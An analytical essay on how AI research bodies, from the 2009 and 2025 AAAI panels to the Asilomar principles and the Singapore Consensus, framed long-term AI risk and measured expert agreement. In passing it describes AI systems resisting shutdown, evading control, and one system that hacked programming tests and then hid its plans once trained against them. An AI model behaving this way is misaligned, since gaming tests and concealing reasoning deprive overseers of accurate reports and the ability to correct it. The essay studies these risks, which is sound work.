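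The signatories' practical requests were more specific. They wanted governments to fund scientists to study large models, encourage good practice in risk assessment, "insightfully regulate applications" and stop criminal uses. They wanted companies to be open about their safety work and to give university researchers access to their models. This access would help outsiders check companies' claims. It would also help the careers of university researchers, and most of the signatories had spent their own careers in universities.

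### The AAAI panel of 2024–2025

Rossi convened a new presidential panel in summer 2024. She wrote in the introduction to its report (AAAI, 2025) that she had "selected a very diverse group of 24 experienced AI researchers". Including Rossi, the panel had 25 members, the same number as in 2009. They held monthly calls until spring 2025 and met in person for one full day in January. Fifteen other people contributed to particular chapters.

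The 2009 panel had included no prominent public advocate of the view that AI could escape control. For the new panel, Rossi invited Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who had argued for that view for years and had signed the pause letter, and had him chair the chapter on ethics and safety with Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, contributed to the chapter on AGI. The panel also included Rodney Brooks, a roboticist known for his skepticism about AI predictions. It had a better spread of opinion than Horvitz's panel, though one person still decided what counted as diverse.

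The report has 17 chapters, on topics ranging from reasoning and hardware to geopolitics. Long-term risk therefore takes up a small part of it.

#### What the ethics and safety chapter argues

Conitzer and Russell describe one concern about advanced AI as "the obvious consequence of making machines more capable than humans", and quote Alan Turing's 1951 remark: "We should have to expect the machines to take control." They argue that an AI system is likely to pursue an objective that differs from what people want, because people find it very difficult to specify an objective correctly. King Midas made this mistake when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. They add that almost any objective gives a system reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, since it can achieve little without them, and that people may be unable to stop a system more capable than they are.

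This argument requires only that somebody builds very capable systems and gives them the wrong objectives. It doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, so it would still apply even if the 2009 panel was right to doubt runaway self-improvement. Its weakest step is probably the claim that people would be unable to intervene if the objectives were wrong. That depends on how capable the system is, how much it can do without permission and whether anyone notices early. Conitzer and Russell seem to accept that these matters are open, because their list of research questions includes what "failsafe AI" would be and what might be early warning signs that systems are escaping human control.

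They also explain why AI researchers had been so reluctant to discuss the subject. The field had gone through several "winters", when funding and interest collapsed after researchers promised too much. Other computer scientists looked down on it, and many people in machine learning avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence". Researchers learned not to speculate about the future and left that to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom. The chapter does not mention the 2009 panel, but its explanation fits the panel rather well. If it is right, some of the scepticism of that time came from a professional habit of caution and was weaker evidence about the risk than it appeared.

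A habit of avoiding speculation can be healthy, and Conitzer and Russell don't say that every warning deserves belief. They report the objection that companies emphasize extreme outcomes to make their products seem important and to distract from harms they already cause. In reply, they doubt that a company benefits from telling people its technology will end humanity, but they accept that immediate harms deserve attention.

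They mainly propose that people who work on present harms and people who work on future ones stop treating each other as rivals. They point out that a self-driving car that hits pedestrians is a safety problem today, and that building AI with a significant chance of wiping out humanity would be an ethical wrong. They cite the campaign against autonomous weapons as a cause both communities had long shared. They also mention a new organisation, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose first conference drew 700 people in February 2025.

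Developers can now steer a model by having it choose responses that fit principles written in plain English, an idea most AI researchers would have laughed at five years earlier. But Conitzer and Russell call today's approaches to alignment, the attempt to make AI do what people really want, "extremely brittle". Their chapter's first main takeaway is that the technical and regulatory mechanisms for dealing with AI's ethical and safety risks do not yet exist. The 2009 panel, by contrast, had wanted to reassure the public.

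#### The survey

Rossi wanted to include "the opinion of the entire AAAI community", so the panel also ran a survey, which 475 people answered. About 20 per cent were students, 67 per cent gave a university as their main affiliation and 19 per cent worked in corporate research. Just over half were in North America. The corporate share looks low, since Rossi wrote that more and more AI researchers work in companies.

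| Chapter | Result |
|---|---|
| AGI | 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI |
| AGI | 70% opposed halting AGI research until people have a way to control such systems fully |
| Reasoning | 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic |
| Factuality and trustworthiness | About 60% disagreed that either problem would soon be solved |
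| Evaluation | 75% agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluating AI was impeding research |
| Ethics and safety | 75% chose misinformation as a pressing ethical challenge, 58.75% privacy and 49.38% responsibility |
| Ethics and safety | 55.63% wanted the short-term and long-term research communities to coordinate more |

Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, so these percentages do not all describe 475 people. Slightly over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 per cent answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body. The ethics and safety chapter gives no total, but its percentages fit a base of 160 almost exactly. On that base, 49.38 per cent is 79 people, and 71.88 per cent, the share who favoured technical research on safety, is 115. If so, about a third of the respondents answered the ethics and safety questions, and they were probably the ones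 who cared most about the subject. Alan Mackworth, who chaired the chapter on embodied AI, warned readers about this kind of self-selection, and his warning applies equally to the rest of the survey.

Conitzer and Russell devoted much of their history of the subject to machines taking control, but the summary of responses to AAAI's community survey on AI safety does not include how many people found that plausible or worrying. One question covered the relationship between short-term ethics and "long-term speculative research", but the majority who wanted more coordination could include both people who thought extinction likely and people who thought it absurd. AAAI therefore could not tell from the survey whether the scepticism of 2009 was still the majority view.

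The AGI questions are more relevant. The 76 per cent figure, the survey's most famous result, doesn't show that most AI researchers think AGI is far away, although people sometimes cite it as evidence of this. A respondent could expect scaling alone to fail but some new technique to succeed within five years. "Current approaches" is also vague, because developers combine larger models with new training methods, and two respondents might disagree about when the result stops being current. However, the answers on symbolic techniques suggest that many respondents thought something substantially different would be necessary.

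AI100's third panel found that scaling was running into the cost of computing power and shortages of high-quality data, and it expected smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason to drive the next phase. But it also found that insiders had underestimated scaling before. Wooldridge, who chaired the panel, also sat on AAAI's, and Norvig contributed to AAAI's AGI chapter before he joined Wooldridge's panel, so these findings were not criticism of the AAAI community's judgment by outsiders.

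The 70 per cent who opposed a halt were rejecting a proposal to stop research until people can *fully* control AGI. Such a halt might be permanent, since full control of a very capable system may be unattainable. FLI's pause letter had asked for six months, and the survey doesn't show how many of those who opposed the halt supported that shorter pause.

#### How the panel handled disagreement

The 2025 report is much easier to scrutinize than the two chairs' 2009 summary. It names the chairs of each chapter, so readers can attribute the argument about machines taking control to Conitzer and Russell. It also includes survey results, which show where respondents disagreed with the experts. In the chapter on reasoning, Christian Bessiere, Holger Hoos and Subbarao Kambhampati stress the importance of methods that guarantee correct answers, but only 37.4 per cent of respondents thought such a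 guarantee necessary for something to count as reasoning. The chairs reported this figure and suggested explaining formal methods better.

Some respondents to the ethics questions called AI ethics too vague and too politically influenced to be much use. Others thought regulation was ineffective because people ignored existing standards.

Disagreement within the panel is harder to find. Rossi says the members discussed the content and commented on each other's chapters, but reports no votes. A note at the front attributes the findings to "the panel members" but doesn't specify whether all of them accepted every chapter. Brooks and Russell probably wouldn't give the same account of long-term risk, but a reader can't tell whether Brooks objected to Russell's chapter, persuaded him to soften it, or left it alone because it was someone else's responsibility.

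### ACM and IEEE

IEEE came closest to addressing superintelligence directly. In December 2016 its Global Initiative on ethics and autonomous systems published a draft called *Ethically Aligned Design*, followed by a second version a year later. Both had a chapter on the safety of AGI and "artificial superintelligence". *Ethically Aligned Design* said future AI might change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolutions had, and advised developers to put much more effort into safety as their systems became more capable.

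This is limited evidence of engineers' opinion, for two reasons. First, the committee's co-chairs were Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that had warned about superintelligence for years, and Richard Mallah, who worked for FLI. IEEE had in effect let people from organisations already concerned about the risk use its name and drafting process. Second, the initiative stated that the document was not a position, policy statement or formal report of IEEE. After the two drafts, the initiative dropped the chapter on AGI and superintelligence from the "first edition" it published in 2019.

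IEEE's board of directors must approve any formal position for the whole institute. IEEE-USA, which represents members in the United States, has its own board, which must approve statements drafted by specialist committees. Board approval makes a position more authoritative than *Ethically Aligned Design*, but only a few dozen people make the decision, and the half a million members do not vote on the text.

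ACM similarly assigns public policy statements to its Technology Policy Council and regional committees. In June 2023, the council adopted principles on generative AI, which concern the systems that companies were then selling. The principles call for limits on high-risk uses, with human oversight and adequate safeguards, and do not address superintelligence.

ACM's code of ethics may be more relevant, although it mentions neither AGI nor extinction. Under the current version, which ACM's elected council adopted in 2018, computing professionals should take "extraordinary care" to identify and reduce the risks of machine learning systems. If they can't reliably predict a system's future risks, they must reassess it frequently as it evolves in use, or not deploy it. Someone who accepted Conitzer and Russell's account of how little anyone can guarantee about advanced AI could use this rule to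 argue against releasing it. Unlike the AAAI letter and both AAAI panel reports, the code is a commitment that ACM's members accept when they join, and ACM can discipline or expel those who break it.

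## Research agendas agreed in 2015 and 2025

In the texts from AAAI, ACM and IEEE, members did not adopt a common view of how large the long-term risk from AI is. A research agenda can leave that question open, because researchers need to agree only that a problem deserves some study. FLI secured this kind of agreement in January 2015, as did a conference organised by Singapore in April 2025.

### The Puerto Rico conference

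The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges" in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 2–5 January 2015. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), funding and organisational support came from FLI, the Cambridge centre CSER and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who had also co-founded FLI and CSER. The 11 members of the scientific organising committee included Horvitz and Selman, all three founders of the AI company DeepMind, Stuart Russell, and Francesca Rossi, who later became AAAI's president.

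The organisers invited the people whom AAAI had left out of its 2009 panel. Nick Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and Vernor Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky joined the discussion. Bill Hibbard and Wendell Wallach, who had both commented on the AAAI panel from outside, also attended. The caption to the group photograph names 79 people, including five of the 2009 panelists. Ten of the 79 worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) or at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, two small organisations that studied dangers of this kind. These organisations made up a far smaller share of AI research as a whole, so the participants were not a representative sample of the field.

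The organisers admitted no journalists, and participants could not share each other's remarks without permission. *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that FLI did not make the conference public until it was over. The biologists of 1975 had let reporters watch them argue. FLI wanted candid discussion and may well have got it, but as a result outsiders can't tell who objected to what.

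### The letter, its signatories and the attached paper

The open letter that followed, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, is very mild. Its signatories recommend "expanded research" to make increasingly capable AI systems robust and beneficial, and add that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They claim consensus only that AI research is progressing steadily and that its impact on society will probably grow. The letter does not use the terms "extinction", "superintelligence" or "loss of control".

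This wording attracted people who agreed on little else. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI laboratory, signed the same text as Yudkowsky. At least eight of the 25 members of AAAI's 2009 panel signed, as did Vinge, Hibbard and Itamar Arel, who had all responded to that panel in print. When AAAI's magazine printed the letter, its editor noted that filmmakers, students and health-care professionals had also signed.

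The letter came with a longer paper of the same title by Russell, Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and FLI's president. János Kramár and Richard Mallah, two of the conference's local organisers, had major input into the first draft. People at the conference then commented on it. The three authors thank Horvitz, Selman, Dietterich and Hibbard, among others, but mention no vote. One version of the paper is dated 23 January, so they were still revising it after the letter came out. Signatories endorsed the letter's general recommendation, and Russell, Dewey and Tegmark offered the paper's contents only as examples of research that would fit it.

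### What the 2015 paper proposes

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark begin the short-term part with economics and law. They want forecasts of which jobs machines will take over and in what order. They also ask who should be liable if self-driving cars halve the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, since the makers might still face 20,000 lawsuits over the remaining deaths. They then divide the technical work on reliable AI into four problems.

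Verification, which the paper sums up as "Did I build the system right?", means proving that a system satisfies certain formal requirements. The paper's example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers checked mathematically against a formal specification. AI is harder to verify than ordinary software because a robot's designers only partly know the surroundings it will operate in, and because a system that learns may later behave differently than it did in testing.

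Validity concerns whether the requirements were the correct ones: "Did I build the right system?" A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A verified system can still go wrong if φ is false in the real world or ψ is not what people wanted. Suppose somebody tells a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. Its owner should have asked for a clean floor. No proof can catch this mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against.

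Security means preventing unauthorised people from deliberately manipulating a system. The paper cites Heartbleed, a bug in widely used encryption software, as the type of flaw that better-designed hardware and software could make rarer. Control means that people can still meaningfully control the system once it is running, a question the paper puts as "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" Its test case is the handover between an automated car and its driver.

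The long-term part covers the same four problems for AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks. Here the difficulties look quite different:

- A system that rewrites itself would need to verify its successors. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot establish its own consistency, so the obvious way of proving that an equally powerful successor reasons reliably does not work.
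- On validity, people would have to specify their preferences across nearly every domain. Even turning a body of law into a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, was far beyond anyone in 2015. The authors suggest that a system might infer what people want by watching what they do.
- If researchers cannot solve validity and control, they may need secure "containers" for AI that would behave badly outside them.
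- The authors want research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist shutdown or correction in order to finish a task.

A sceptic could work on the car handover for a whole career without accepting anything in this second list. That made the paper easy to support, so support for it does not show how many researchers wanted the long-term work.

### The argument and evidence for long-term research

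Russell, Dewey and Tegmark argue that the extra long-term research is worthwhile if there is a "non-negligible probability" that researchers will build such AI in the foreseeable future. They concede that estimates vary widely, but argue that few people would say with great confidence that the probability is negligible, given how badly experts have done at ruling technologies out. For example, the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. They think a modest investment in research makes sense for the same reason that homeowners buy insurance without expecting a fire.

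Most readers would probably accept the conclusion if the sum were small enough, but the examples are one-sided, and a sceptic could cite the unmet promises that preceded AI's "winters". The insurance comparison is also incomplete, because a homeowner knows what the house is worth and that the insurer will pay. The value of safety research depends on how likely very capable AI is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm the research would prevent. The authors concentrate on the likelihood. They say little about whether work done in 2015 would still help decades later, beyond their opinion that some of it looks tractable.

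"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" (2015) presents itself as a natural continuation of the 2009 panel's work, but it quotes the panel selectively. Its section on long-term control quotes Horvitz and Selman on the panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion, then skips with an ellipsis to the panel's wish for more research. The omitted words express scepticism about a singularity and about large-scale loss of control, which was the subject of the section. Anyone who knew the panel only from this paper would think it more sympathetic to such concerns than it was. But the panel did ask for research on verification, and both its chairs commented on the paper's draft and signed the accompanying open letter.

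The rest of the long-term evidence is mostly theoretical. The authors rely on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, on earlier arguments that AI would seek resources and resist shutdown, and on at least five technical reports from MIRI. The systems in question did not yet exist, so the authors had no experiments on them to cite, and they acknowledge that little work had been done on some of these topics. The short-term part draws on a wider range of evidence, including studies of employment, weapons law and software engineering.

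### How leading members of the 2009 panel differed

In his slides for the Puerto Rico session, Selman described a change of sentiment among "a good fraction of AI researchers" over the previous five years, but gave no figures. His main explanation was that machine perception had begun to work. For 50 years, researchers had developed planning and reasoning methods on the assumption that something else would supply information about the system's surroundings. In his view, even Stanley, the Stanford car of 2005, had driven "blind". Once machines could see and hear, all those older methods became useful in the real world.

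Selman also pointed to larger datasets, faster computers and commercial investment on a scale new to the field. He admitted that researchers had not predicted the success of deep learning, and that many had moved away from neural networks before it came. The panel's only recorded reason for scepticism was that no existing project could lead to self-improving machines. Selman's admission undermines that reason, because it shows that the panelists misjudged the prospects of existing projects. It doesn't show that self-improvement would keep accelerating. Selman's reasons all concern the speed of progress, and someone could accept them all and still expect progress to level off.

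He found no consensus on what to do. The biologists of 1975 could physically contain their experiments. AI researchers, however, might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would struggle to restrict the face recognition and navigation software used in them. He thought it more promising to agree on safeguards, such as provable limits on behaviour or a separate AI module that monitors the main system.

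Dietterich and Horvitz, who had also signed the letter, placed the emphasis elsewhere in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 26 January 2015. They wrote that new technologies naturally generate "new anxieties". Readers on LessWrong disagreed over whether the post played down the danger. One, in *Misleading title removed*, quoted it as placing doomsday scenarios more in the realm of science fiction, and another replied that the excerpt left out the post's call for greater efforts on safety. In March, Dietterich told Oregon State University that machines becoming self-aware and trying to exterminate people was more science fiction than scientific fact. That view is compatible with Russell's argument about badly chosen objectives, which doesn't require self-awareness.

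Dietterich and Horvitz set out their position most fully that October in *Rise of Concerns About AI*, published in Communications of the ACM. They objected that an intelligence explosion "runs counter to our current understandings" of the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. Some problems become so much harder as they grow that extra intelligence helps little. This argument is better than any in the 2009 interim report, but it may prove less than it seems to, because complexity theory mostly concerns the hardest cases of a problem, and an AI could far outperform people without solving those. Dietterich and Horvitz also allowed that self-design might produce "significant jumps in competencies", and noted that nobody had studied the possibility formally.

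They wanted computer scientists to keep investigating loss of control, even if the danger seemed slight and distant. But they thought it more important to concentrate on five nearer risks: programming errors, cyberattacks, machines taking instructions too literally, confused handovers between people and machines, and the economic effects of automation. Four of the five are similar to items in the short-term section of the 2015 paper.

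Dietterich and Horvitz disagreed with Russell mainly about machines that follow instructions too literally. Their example was a self-driving car that is told to reach the airport as quickly as possible and drives at 125 mph. They recognised that many stories about superintelligence are versions of this, but called it "not a new problem" and expected a well-designed system to work out what people mean and ask when unsure. Russell and his co-authors thought the same error would become much harder to correct as systems grew more capable. The letter's wording was compatible with both views, so a signature does not show which one the signatory held.

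### The Singapore Consensus

Ten years later, a government convened the meeting. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) report in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that more than 100 people from 11 countries attended the one-day exchange on 26 April 2025. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, academics from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and officials from government AI safety institutes in several countries. Everyone contributed as an individual, so the text does not commit their employers.

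A planning committee of eight, including Russell, Tegmark and Bengio, prepared a consultation draft from existing reviews and research plans. The organisers sent it to all participants, and the writers revised it over several rounds of written and in-person feedback, aiming for "points of broad consensus". They published no vote, approval threshold or list of objections, so a proposal that a quarter of participants disliked could have been kept or dropped with no public record of the disagreement. The document lists participants as contributors, which is a weaker commitment than a signature.

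The writers limited themselves to technical research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide range of tasks, and grouped the work into three areas:

- risk assessment, which covers measuring what AI systems can do, how they affect people and how likely they are to cause harm;
- development, which covers specifying what a system should do, building it to that specification and checking the result;
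- control, which covers monitoring systems after release and intervening when necessary.

They also looked for research that competitors could share without harming their own interests, as Boeing and Airbus do with safety information. One example is warning others that a new system could help criminals. They acknowledge that sharing methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a system would be riskier.

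Singapore held a second exchange on 18–19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) added societal resilience as a fourth area because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They also added a companion report on AI agents, which act with little human oversight. They described the dangers more bluntly than their predecessors had, warning that a major biological attack using AI "may be possible within months or years" and that AI's ability to undermine oversight had become a major practical obstacle to safety testing. Yet they thought developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. If so, the main problem in those cases was a lack of incentives, which a technical research agenda can do little about.

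### The two agendas compared

| Subject | 2015 paper | 2025 Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proofs about software, robots and self-modifying AI | Formal proofs, robustness tests, and looking inside models to see why they act as they do |
| Validity | Badly chosen objectives; learning what people want | The same, plus preferences that change or that differ between people |
| Security | Cyberattacks; containers for AI that might misbehave | Resistance to tampering; protection against model theft; tests of AI's hacking ability |
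| Control | Handovers to people; systems that accept shutdown | Monitoring and intervention, for single systems and for the wider AI ecosystem |
| Risk assessment | No section of its own | One of three main areas |
| Jobs, law and policy | Two of the three short-term headings | Policy research excluded; effects on work are something to measure |
| Loss of control | Superintelligence and intelligence explosion as topics within control | A section on assessing how likely it is |

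The close overlap between the two documents is weak evidence that two groups of experts reached the same conclusions independently, because Russell and Tegmark helped write both. The 2025 text repeats the questions "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?" almost word for word. Both documents also quote Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni's 1994 remark that society will reject autonomous agents unless there is a credible way to make them safe.

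Risk assessment is the largest addition, and it reflects the fact that there were now real cases to assess. In 2015 the authors warned that a capable system might manipulate its own reward signal. Song and colleagues could describe an actual system that wrote "let's hack" and then passed programming tests without solving the problems. When its developer trained it not to make such plans, it learned to hide them. The newer agenda therefore doesn't depend on assumptions about AI that somebody might build one day, except in its section on loss of control.

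That section also discusses how likely the risk is, which such statements usually do not. It acknowledges "a lack of expert consensus", quotes a summary of the competing opinions, and treats the disagreement as a reason to develop better ways of estimating the risk. It does not say which participants held which opinion.

### Disagreement in the International AI Safety Report

The summary they quote comes from a review of the scientific evidence, which Britain commissioned Bengio to lead after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, with a secretariat at Britain's AI Safety Institute (UK government, 2025). The review makes no policy recommendations. Thirty governments, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated an advisory panel, but the writers had full discretion over the content. Dietterich and Russell have served as senior advisers.

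Bengio (2025) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* on behalf of 96 experts who "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". They agreed that existing AI could not escape human control, but disagreed about the next several years. Some considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and some saw a modest likelihood that deserved attention because the harm could be so severe. They traced the disagreement to two conditions for losing control: AI would have to gain the necessary abilities and use them against people's wishes. They could not rule out AI gaining those abilities within several years if progress is extremely rapid, but thought this unlikely if progress is slower.

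The same approach lets a reader see where an argument is weak. The report describes some mathematical models that support the argument that most goals give a capable system a reason to evade control. It then points out that key models wrongly assume that every way a system might generalise from its training is equally likely. An agenda that only listed "study generalisation" would have left the reader unaware that an important argument about extinction partly depends on how systems generalise.

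*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (May 2024) cited the CAIS statement on extinction but cautioned that it did not explicitly mention loss of control. The January 2025 edition said that loss of control was among the concerns behind the statement. Many signatories probably had that concern, but the statement's text doesn't establish it.

The February 2026 edition is narrower, covering only risks from the most advanced systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes the disagreement over loss of control to differing expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will deploy it. But it reduces the three opinions to two, that loss of control is implausible or that it is likely enough to merit attention, so experts who think it more likely than not no longer have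 their own category. The report cites six works for the belief that human extinction is plausible and four for the belief that such catastrophes are not. Neither edition states how many contributors took each side.

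## The 2017 Asilomar principles and the 90 per cent rule

Researchers who supported the 2015 and 2025 agendas had to agree only on which problems deserved work. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute sought agreement on a harder question, how people should develop and use AI, including AI far more capable than humans. It brought AI researchers together with executives, economists, lawyers and philosophers at Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975. The institute hoped to discern the AI community's "shared vision for AI, should it exist".

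### How the organisers made the list

The organisers started with recently published reports and principles from other groups, including Stanford's AI100 panel, IEEE, the White House and an industry group called the Partnership on AI. According to Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), Lucas Perry of FLI read every such document the team could find and extracted the opinions. The team grouped similar ones, cut what Tegmark calls "redundant bureaucratic verbiage", and added some influential views that people had expressed only informally. The list was still ambiguous and in places contradictory. In December the team sent it to the conference participants and revised it heavily in response to their suggestions.

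The conference ran for two and a half days, from 6 to 8 January. Small groups discussed the principles that interested them most and came back with amendments, new principles and sometimes rival versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed all attendees about every version of every principle. They kept the 23 that at least 90 per cent supported and passed a sign-up sheet around the auditorium.

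The organisers chose the 90 per cent bar after they had seen the results. Tegmark writes that the level of agreement in the final survey astonished them and "allowed us to set a high bar". If agreement had been weaker, FLI could have set the bar at 75 per cent and still published a list. There is no sign that the organisers picked the figure to protect their favourite principles, though, because some of Tegmark's were dropped.

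The mild wording of many principles was probably not an attempt to meet the 90 per cent threshold, since it did not yet exist when they were drafted. But according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the small groups were discussing "what basic principles we could all agree on", and people with that aim tend to drop contentious phrases whatever the threshold.

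### Who voted, and what FLI published

Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, names 156 attendees and leaves one person in the group photograph unidentified. The list omits two speakers, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Subbarao Kambhampati of AAAI, who Tegmark says arrived late. So at least 159 people attended, slightly more than IIIM's figure and far fewer than Blue and Hogan report.

FLI surveyed the "full set of attendees", but neither FLI nor Tegmark says how many people replied, and the 90 per cent may refer only to those who did. If 100 people filled in the final survey, a principle would have needed only 90 supporters, fewer than three in five of those who came.

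The attendees were not a random sample of AI researchers. Nine were FLI's local organisers, and another 25 had spoken at a workshop earlier that week as recipients of FLI grants. These 34 people probably affected the results less than one might expect. If 157 people voted and all 34 said yes, a principle that just passed with 142 votes would still have had the support of 88 per cent of the other voters.

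The invitations mattered more. Scott Alexander, a blogger who attended, wrote in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) that most attendees were American or European and lacked similar contacts in China and Russia. But FLI also invited people who did not agree with it. Eight of the 25 members of AAAI's 2009 panel came, and both of that panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman, sat on the conference's organising committee.

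FLI and Tegmark published few numbers about the vote. Every principle had at least 90 per cent support, and some had more than 97 per cent. Neither account gives the wording of the survey question or the share for any particular principle, so an outsider can't tell whether the principles on superintelligence had more or less support than the ones on privacy.

In an endnote to his book, Tegmark quotes one rejected principle, "Consciousness caution", under which people should avoid strong assumptions about whether advanced AI would "possess or require consciousness or feelings". The drafters reworded it many times and in the last version replaced "consciousness" with "subjective experience", but it got only 88 per cent. If 157 people voted, four more supporters would have been enough for it to pass. Tegmark mentions that other popular principles also fell short, but does not list them.

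### The three groups of principles

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has the full text, in three groups.

| Group | Principles | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Research issues | 1–5 | The goal and funding of AI research, links with policymakers, cooperation between developers |
| Ethics and values | 6–18 | Safety, explanations of harm and of court decisions, designers' responsibility, human values, privacy, shared benefits, human control, autonomous weapons |
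| Longer-term issues | 19–23 | Limits on AI's abilities, the importance of advanced AI, catastrophic risk, self-improving systems, superintelligence |

Most of the first 18 principles could have appeared in any of the reports that Perry read. The last five concern long-term risk.

**Capability caution (19).** The participants disagreed about how far AI would go. At the workshop that week, one panel was titled "Will we ever build human-level AI?" and another discussed whether self-improving AI would take off quickly, slowly or not at all. A principle that predicted superintelligence, or ruled it out, would have divided them. Principle 19 instead opens with "There being no consensus", so somebody who expects superintelligence in 20 years and somebody who doubts it will ever arrive can both sign without changing their minds.

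The conclusion that follows is one-sided. People should avoid "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities", but there is no matching warning against assuming that there are no limits. Principle 19 therefore rules out insisting that superintelligence is impossible, as Tegmark points out, but not being equally certain that it is coming. A sceptic who merely thinks superintelligence improbable can still sign without giving anything up, which is probably why so many did. The principle on consciousness began with the same four words but was rejected.

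In Principle 20 (Importance), the participants agreed that advanced AI "could represent a profound change" for life on Earth, and that people should manage it with "commensurate care and resources". The wording is very mild, since "could" requires only that such a change be possible, and "advanced" is undefined. Blue and Hogan note that FLI quoted this principle in its 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training. Nobody at Asilomar had voted on such a pause.

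Principle 21, "Risks", is the only one of the 23 that mentions "existential risks". It requires efforts to reduce such risks to be "commensurate with their expected impact", which normally means the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. For a catastrophe that would kill all of the roughly 7.5 billion people then alive, a 10 per cent probability gives 750 million expected deaths. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended and signed, used 0.000001 per cent as his example of a tiny probability, which gives 75. People with either estimate can support principle 21, but they would disagree about almost any budget for reducing the risk.

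Lin had the opposite worry. He told Conn (2017), in *Patrick Lin Interview*, that when a catastrophe is large enough, the numbers "might break the math" and justify enormous efforts against a very remote risk. His own figures don't support this if only living people count, because 75 expected deaths is small for a global problem. The worry becomes serious if future generations count too. If a trillion future lives are included, the same probability gives 10,000 expected deaths, and the total rises with the number of future people assumed.

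Tegmark thinks principle 21 has "real teeth" because it rules out the view that research on existential risk from AI is a total waste. That seems too strong, since a person who believes the expected impact of the risk is close to zero can hold that the commensurate amount of research is close to zero.

**Recursive self-improvement (22).** Developers must apply "strict safety and control measures" to systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to rapid growth. This rule is demanding for anyone who builds such a system, but somebody who shared the 2009 panel's doubts about an intelligence explosion could still vote for it, because they would not expect anyone to build one.

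**Common good (23).** Developers should create superintelligence only in the service of "widely shared ethical ideals" and for all of humanity, "rather than one state or organization". The principle does not address whether anyone should build superintelligence at all. Lin considered it perhaps the most ambitious principle and asked what the shared ideals were.

Blue and Hogan argue that the principles as a whole assume AI will become superintelligent. Many participants did expect that, but principle 19 does not require that belief, and the others apply only if such systems arrive. Blue and Hogan's complaint about optimism is fairer. In the opening statement, AI guided by the principles "will offer amazing opportunities", whereas in principle 20 it only "could" bring profound change.

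The five principles still go much further than the 2015 letter. Tegmark recalls that the letter's most frightening word was "pitfalls", and he is sure that the Puerto Rico participants would not have adopted the 2017 list. This is his impression, since FLI never asked them to adopt it, but he organised both meetings and was well placed to judge.

### How many people supported the whole list

A principle could pass even if a tenth of the voters objected to it. The number of people who accepted all 23 principles depends on whether the same people objected each time.

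Suppose that every principle had exactly 90 per cent support. If the same tenth of the voters rejected every principle, the other 90 per cent would have supported the full list. If each person's votes on different principles were independent, about 9 per cent (0.9²³) would have supported all 23, or 14 people out of 157. If ten of the principles were each rejected by a different tenth of the voters, nobody would have supported the full list. In all three cases, the average voter would have supported 20.7 of the 23 principles.

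| Assumed support for each principle | Same dissenters each time | Independent dissent | Dissent spread as widely as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, all 23 principles | 90% | 9% | 0% |
| 97%, all 23 principles | 97% | 50% | 31% |
| 90%, the five longer-term principles only | 90% | 59% | 50% |

The bottom row is the most useful for long-term risk. If each of the five longer-term principles had at least 90 per cent support, then at most 10 per cent of voters failed to support each one, and at most half failed to support one or more. At least half must therefore have supported all five. The "overall" scepticism that Horvitz and Selman reported in 2009 can't be converted into a comparable figure.

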